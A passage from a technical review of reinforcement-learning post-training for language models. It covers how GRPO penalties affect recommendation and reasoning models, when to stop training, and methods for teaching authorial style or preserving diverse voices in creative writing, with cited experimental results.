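Chen and colleagues then trained with only the positive advantages (rewards) or only the negative ones (penalties). With rewards only, the loss disappeared, and so did the improvement in the top ten. With penalties only, the top-500 measure fell by 19 to 21 points on the two datasets they tested. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse, that penalties preserved the range of answers and rewards narrowed it.

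A wrong answer to one maths problem is seldom the right answer to a similar one, but a printer cartridge that one customer didn't buy may be just what a similar customer buys next. Because the model shares its parameters across users, penalising a product for one customer lowers its score for others. Chen and colleagues could predict the damage before training by counting how often each product would be rewarded and penalised. Users whose next purchase had the worst record of rewards and penalties lost 27.4 points on the top-500 measure, while those whose purchase had a positive record gained about three.

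Their remedy adds a loss term that preserves the starting model's relative scores for 16 products outside the rollouts. It brought the top-500 measure back to 52.1% and kept the gain in the top ten. Finding answers outside the rollouts is easy when a catalogue contains every possible answer. There is no such list of essays or proofs for a language model, although the stored solutions in TAR's replay play a similar role.

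Open-ended writing probably resembles recommendation more than maths. If a reward compares each story with a single reference story, most good alternatives will score badly. A preference reward has a milder form of the same problem, because GRPO penalises any response that scores below its group's average. In a group of two drafts with scores of 0.80 and 0.75, the second gets an advantage of −1 even if both are excellent.

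### Weighting the penalties and knowing when to stop

Before changing any weights, a developer should read a sample of the low-reward rollouts. If many are good answers, heavier penalties will remove useful variety, so repairing the checker first makes more sense. For preference rewards, one cautious option is to penalise only responses below a fixed quality standard, though none of these studies tested that.

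If the rejections are reliable, halving the positive advantages is a reasonable start. The much lower weight of 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE suits a strong starting model whose users will sample many attempts. Weighted-REINFORCE beat GRPO's average accuracy by 2.0 to 2.8 points on all three of Tang and colleagues' models, including the two that negative-only training had damaged. A small reward for correct answers therefore seems to be enough to prevent that damage. Removing the reward is hard to justify unless the checker's passes are unreliable, as they were in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

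Groups with no correct rollout should get little or no penalty. Any extra weight on penalties should also fade during the run, as it does in A3PO, because the benefits come early and the instability builds up.

None of the papers gives a numerical threshold for stopping training, but several describe signs of failure. The clearest is out-of-place text, such as irrelevant words or garbled characters. Earlier warnings are responses that keep getting longer without becoming more accurate, and a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generating program and those computed by the training program. Rising entropy is a reason to stop only if accuracy on held-out problems is also falling, because in GRPO-N entropy climbed well above the starting model's level while accuracy stayed competitive.

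As a further check, the developer can use Deng and colleagues' measurement, storing some correct solutions before training, including a few that use unusual methods, and tracking their log-probabilities. If all of these fall and accuracy isn't improving, the penalties are probably suppressing steps that right and wrong answers share. If only those of the unusual solutions fall, the policy is narrowing in the ordinary way, and replay is a better response than a heavier penalty. Once garbled text appears, the safest course is to return to a checkpoint from before the decline and resume with more weight on correct answers.

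## Training for a distinctive writing style, and whether negative samples help

A developer who dislikes a model's default prose may want it to imitate one voice, such as Jane Austen's, or to keep many voices available. These goals can conflict, because a model that writes everything like Austen has a new default voice rather than a range of voices. Similarity to an author's books measures imitation, but not how many voices a model can still use.

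### Imitating one author with GRPO

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to write like each of four novelists, with one novel as the reference for each: Mark Twain (*Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*), Jane Austen (*Pride and Prejudice*), Charles Dickens (*A Tale of Two Cities*) and Thomas Hardy (*Tess of the d'Urbervilles*).

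Such a run needs a judge that scores style rather than subject. Ordinary embeddings do this badly. With the embedding model Liu and colleagues chose, the average similarity was 0.72 between two passages by the same author and 0.66 between passages by different authors. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 pairs of passages from 978 books by 489 authors. Both passages in a pair came from books on the same subject, which made it harder for the model to rely on topic. The target score was 1 for passages from different books by one author and 0 for passages from books by different authors. After fine-tuning, the average similarity was 0.68 for the same author and 0.27 for different authors.

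The judge also needs to give partial credit, because early in training every story resembles the author's style only a little. To create intermediate examples, another language model rewrote between 10% and 90% of the sentences in some passages. Two passages by the same author, each with 30% of its sentences rewritten, had a target score of 0.7.

After supervised fine-tuning on generated stories, GRPO training began. Each prompt combined a plot with a 1,500-word passage from the novel, and the policy wrote 16 stories. The reward was

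$$r=0.6\,r_{\text{style}}+0.3\,r_{\text{content}}+0.1\,r_{\text{complete}}$$

The style reward is the judge's similarity score for the story and the passage. For the content reward, a second language model checks that the story follows the plot and rates its grammar, clarity, coherence and concision. It gives a low score to any story that contains the author's name or the book's title. The completeness reward gives full marks to a story of 1,200 to 1,600 words whose last line is "THE END".

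None of these rewards directly measures whether the story reaches an ending. A story could break off after 1,300 words with "THE END" tacked on and still get full marks for completeness, and the content rubric excludes plot quality. Liu and colleagues report style scores but not how many stories were really finished, so anyone repeating the run should check the endings separately.

They chose the KL weight by testing five values on Twain. With weights of 0.002 and 0.005, the reward improved little and training became unstable. A weight of 0.0005 did slightly better than no penalty, so they used it for all four authors. It is one-eightieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, too small to protect variety much.

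The next table shows style scores on 200 test prompts per author. A score of 1 means a story is at least as close to the novel as the closest quarter of same-author pairs are to each other.

| Author | Trained 8B model | GPT-oss-120B, prompted | GPT-oss-120B, prompted with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Twain | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Hardy | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Dickens | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

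The training clearly taught the models to score higher with the judge, but readers might not recognise the style as Austen's. The same judge supplied both the reward and the test score, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may still partly reflect vocabulary and subject. The ten test plots were left out of GRPO training, but the earlier fine-tuning had used them as part of the same set of 50. A stricter test would use new plots, a different judge and human readers.

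Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores for Dickens and Hardy to features the models failed to learn, such as French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* and dialect in *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*. They also warn that training on so few plots can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings. A policy can therefore get a high style score by learning the most regular features of an author's style and using them every time. Liu and colleagues expected GRPO to allow more varied output than DPO, but they didn't measure variety.

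### Rewarding any of several styles

A developer might try to keep four authors' voices in one policy by rewarding each story for its similarity to the author it most resembles. This reward would favour the author who is easiest to imitate.

Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to use each voice and can reach the scores in the table. With a weight of 0.6 on style, the reward for an Austen story is 0.013 higher than for a Twain story and 0.106 higher than for a Dickens story. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a KL weight of 0.0005 would make Austen about 300 billion times as likely as Twain. A KL weight of 0.04 would make Austen 1.4 times as likely as Twain and 14 times as likely as Dickens.

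Equal rewards wouldn't solve the problem, because when one of several equally good answers starts out slightly more likely, GRPO also increases its lead. In the SQL experiment described earlier, GRPO moved most of a model's responses into a single style out of five.

A safer design is to name the author in the prompt and score the story only against that author. Training then compares a good Dickens story only with other attempts at Dickens. This should keep several voices available on request, although Liu and colleagues didn't test it. It wouldn't make the model vary its voice when the prompt names no author.

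### Low-scoring drafts

No study appears to have isolated the effect of negative samples on style. That would require training the same model on the same positive examples, with and without negatives, and comparing how it writes. "Negative sample" can mean a draft with a low reward, a piece of the model's own prose used as a counterexample in training, or a phrase on a list to avoid.

Every GRPO-style run already penalises drafts that score below their group's average. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this penalty for drafts that break an explicit instruction, such as a word limit, by subtracting enough from their rewards to guarantee negative advantages. Suppose three drafts score 9, 8 and 2, and the second is too long. Subtracting 4 from its score leaves 9, 4 and 2, with a mean of 5, so only the first draft gains probability.

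With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the win rate against expert-chosen reference answers from 3.9% to 11.6%, compared with 6.4% for averaging the quality and instruction scores. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 83.4% to 86.7%, compared with 84.0% for averaging. These are good results for quality and instruction following, but they don't measure style or diversity. Because the penalty applies to the whole draft, it can suppress a distinctive voice when a story runs ten words over its limit.

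*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether low-scoring drafts are useful. The method grades each response against a list of criteria and finds the ones the policy misses most often. It then adds at most five of these to the prompt as hints and samples more responses. An extra loss term trains the policy to produce the guided responses that beat the average unguided one, but from the original prompt, without the hints. This term gives more weight to tokens that are unlikely under the policy, so a token with probability 0.01 gets about nine times the push of one at 0.9.

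In one experiment, Hou and colleagues also trained against the guided responses that scored below average. This lowered the average score on two science benchmarks from 63.1 to 60.4. However, the experiment tested scientific answers rather than writing style, and ordinary GRPO was still penalising low-scoring rollouts both with and without these extra negatives.

The logit calculation in the previous section also gives little reason to expect penalties alone to restore a style, because the responses that gain the most probability from them may be just as generic.

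### A classifier trained on the model's own prose

A developer can also train a classifier, called a *discriminator*, to distinguish human writing from the model's, and reward the policy for text that the discriminator classifies as human. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called VARL, which trains the discriminator alongside the policy and multiplies the discriminator's estimated probability that a text is human by an ordinary reward for correctness or quality.

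If a trait appears in a share $h$ of human texts and a share $m$ of the model's, a perfect discriminator that sees only this trait gives a text that has it a score of

$$D=\frac{h}{h+m}$$

If 10% of human stories are ominous but 50% of the model's are, an ominous story scores $0.1/(0.1+0.5)=0.17$. If 10% of human stories are humorous but only 2% of the model's are, a humorous story scores 0.83. This score falls as the policy writes more humorous stories, and both tones score 0.5 once the model's shares match the human ones. A judge of similarity to Austen doesn't correct the policy in this way, because its reward stays high however often the policy uses her voice.

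Damani and colleagues tested VARL on 25,000 Reddit writing prompts paired with highly rated human stories. They started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and rewarded stories that a judge model preferred to the human one. The discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read full stories, it relied on length, and the policy's story lengths swung widely during training.

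VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. GRPO with the judge's reward alone did slightly better, but more than half its stories were ominous, compared with 10% of human ones. It also overwrote 30% of its stories, while every other method overwrote almost none. VARL's stories varied more across 15 features, such as genre, pacing and amount of dialogue, and their mix was closer to the human one. Ordinary GRPO's stories did not come as close to the human mix, even with the strongest KL penalty tested.

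This is the best evidence that the model's own prose can be useful as a negative example for style. Because the human stories came from many writers, it is stronger evidence for preserving many voices than for imitating one. But Damani and colleagues compared 200 stories from a test set of 200 prompts, so they measured variety across prompts, not among repeated responses to one prompt.

Damani and colleagues' comparisons also come close to separating the effects of positive and negative examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which used only the human stories, moved the mix of features further from the human one and produced stories that lost coherence and repeated themselves. Training with the discriminator alone, which used the human stories as positives and the model's as negatives, stayed close to the human mix and slightly improved the win rate. The negatives may have helped, but the discriminator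 run also started from the fine-tuned model and learned from its own rollouts, which they consider important in itself.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* also proposes adversarial training, in this case for live jamming, where rewards for coherence can make a model's playing less varied.

### Preference pairs

In preference training such as DPO, the rejected response in each pair is the negative sample. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose a rare, high-quality response as the positive and a common, low-quality one as the negative. Story diversity rose by 74.6%, with win rates similar to standard methods. Since the method changes both halves of each pair, the result doesn't show whether rejecting common responses matters as much as preferring rare ones.

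*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts how much each pair counts in the loss. Its methods, Diversified DPO and Diversified ORPO (ORPO is a related form of preference training), measure how far a training response differs in meaning or style from the others for the same prompt, and give more weight to pairs with an unusual response. They therefore emphasize learning from rare good examples, and don't test what the rejected ones contribute.

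Reports disagree on how Diversified DPO affects quality. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the trained models' texts were 23% more diverse, and their quality scores were only 5% lower. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, retrained Diversified DPO on their own data. Only 1.7% of its stories were complete, and human raters gave them 1.8 out of 5 for quality. The two teams used different data and measures of quality, so Diversified DPO may work well only with carefully prepared stories.

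Length can also distort the choice of pairs if more diverse responses tend to be shorter, so *Diverse, not Short* matches responses for length when building pairs. Training on only 3,000 pairs made Llama and Olmo models more varied in both wording and meaning, with small losses or gains in quality.

Ordinary preference tuning doesn't always make wording less varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that it reduced the variety of words and sentence structures in programming tasks but increased it in creative writing.

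### Lists of phrases to avoid

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) finds a model's clichés by comparing how often words and phrases appear in its stories and in human writing. In 2,000 stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text, and the word sequence "heart hammered ribs", with minor words left out, appeared about 1,200 times as often.

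Their sampler removes such phrases while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It can handle 8,000 phrases without harming quality, but the backtracking makes generation 69% to 96% slower.

To avoid that delay, Paech and colleagues train the preference into the model with final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a cliché. If the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the preferred ones "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The loss raises the logits of the preferred tokens relative to the rejected one until they lead by a set margin. Another term keeps the logits of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values.

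FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases from Gemma's stories and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO, trained on the same preference pairs, removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. The difference suggests that negative examples do less damage when training limits how much they can change the model.

Removing a model's overused phrases doesn't necessarily give it a distinctive style. After FTPO, the variety of words in the stories was between 95% and 102% of the original level. Paech and colleagues didn't test whether the plots or voices became more varied, and a princess's name can change while the rest of the story stays the same. A list of phrases works well for removing known habits, but it doesn't give the model an example of a better voice.

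Listing unwanted words in the prompt is less reliable. Paech and colleagues warn that naming them can backfire, and the negative prompts that D K and Hatzel tried had only a limited effect.

### Training on books

The strongest evidence that models can learn to imitate one voice comes from training on positive examples alone. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, and three language models to write short excerpts in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers then judged pairs of excerpts without knowing which were human. When the models were prompted with examples, the writers preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time. When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the writers preferred the model's excerpt 62% of the time.

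Blind judgements by skilled readers are much better evidence of style than the automatic scores for the four classic authors. They also show that a model can learn a convincing voice without being penalised for generic prose. But the excerpts were only 200 to 450 words long, and a preference for one excerpt doesn't show whether ten excerpts would differ.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use books to make a model's output more varied. Their method, DivLM, first trains a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction by many authors. This weakens its ability to follow instructions, so they then add 60% of the difference in weights between the ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base. When they added 40% or less, later training couldn't keep quality high enough, and adding the full difference constrained the model too much for it to become more varied.

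GRPO then rewards variety within groups of ten stories. A judge model classifies each story by genre (nine options), tone (three) and style (descriptive, action-focused or heavy on dialogue). Stories that pass a quality threshold get a higher reward when the group is spread evenly over these categories and when the names of characters and places differ between stories.

The style reward measures how close each style's count is to an even share, so it can penalise a style for being too rare. If a group has eight descriptive stories and one of each other kind, the descriptive ones earn 0.33 and the others 0.67, as intended. But if the split is five, four and one, the rewards are 0.83, 1 and 0.67, so the rarest style earns the least.

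The method still worked well overall. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 test prompts, with ten stories for each:

| Training | Quality | Share of the three styles used | Average diversity reward | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.92 | 54% | 0.38 | 0.125 |
| Fiction only | 0.74 | 68% | 0.57 | 0.174 |
| Diversity rewards only | 0.99 | 58% | 0.45 | 0.167 |
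| Fiction, then a reward for embedding distance | 0.96 | 54% | 0.49 | 0.230 |
| Diversified DPO | 0.53 | 66% | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.226 |

Fiction increased variety more than the diversity rewards did alone, which suggests that the rewards work best when the policy can already produce different kinds of story. Rewarding embedding distance made the stories differ in meaning but reversed the gain in stylistic variety. DivLM narrowed but did not close the gap with human stories for the same prompts, which had an embedding distance of 0.297.

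Human raters also scored sets of five stories per prompt, giving DivLM 3.9 out of 5 for diversity and 4.0 for quality, compared with 3.0 and 1.8 for Diversified DPO. Because the test repeats each prompt, it is more direct evidence against mode collapse than VARL's comparison across prompts. But three broad styles are much less varied than 50 authors' voices, and a model could use all three while keeping the same sentence rhythms.

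*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) instead teaches a model to mark parts of a response where it should write more like a base model. Annotators rated the resulting model's stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases.

RISE-RL's guided examples had a smaller effect on variety. A judge model rated the trained model's sets of six creative responses to each prompt as 5.8% more diverse than the starting model's. Guidance worked best when Hou and colleagues removed it early, which let performance keep improving. When they kept it throughout training, the 14-billion-parameter model's writing score fell 2.8 points from its peak. The method can encourage a particular voice only if the grading criteria describe it.

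### Changing the manner or the content

A model can move away from its default prose without becoming more varied. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) compared three ways of making Qwen3-8B more creative. Two of them train the model itself, one with DARLING, which rewards differences in meaning, and the other with a GRPO version of Diversified DPO, which multiplies quality by embedding distance. The third, the paper's own method, leaves Qwen3-8B unchanged and trains a second model to write a short suggestion for each prompt, such as having a time traveller notice an object that shouldn't exist in that era.

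One measure of change in style compares how often responses use function words, such as "the" and "of", with the original model's usage. Writers choose these words largely by habit, so their frequency depends more on style than on subject. On a scale where 0 means no change, creative priming scored 0.045, Diversified GRPO 0.087 and DARLING 0.138.

The larger changes under Diversified GRPO and DARLING moved the model from one default style towards another, without producing a range of voices. Diversified GRPO tended to give very short answers, while DARLING's were long and full of lists and bold text. Raising the group size from eight to 64 made this clearer for Diversified GRPO. Its responses moved further from the original model's, but the number of different responses among 64 attempts fell from 33 to 25, and quality fell too.

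Creative priming produced 45 different responses in 64 attempts, up from 18 for the original model, but quality fell from 90.5 to 85.7 out of 100. It also worked with models that were not used in its training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from about three different responses to 28, and quality rose. The method requires an extra generation step for every response.

Based on these results, creative priming suits someone who wants new ideas in a familiar manner better than someone who wants a new voice, because the suggestions mostly change what the model writes about. The responding model's weights also stay fixed, so a suggestion can't bring out a style that the model never learned. To teach it such a style, a developer needs examples, as in the fine-tuning on authors' books.
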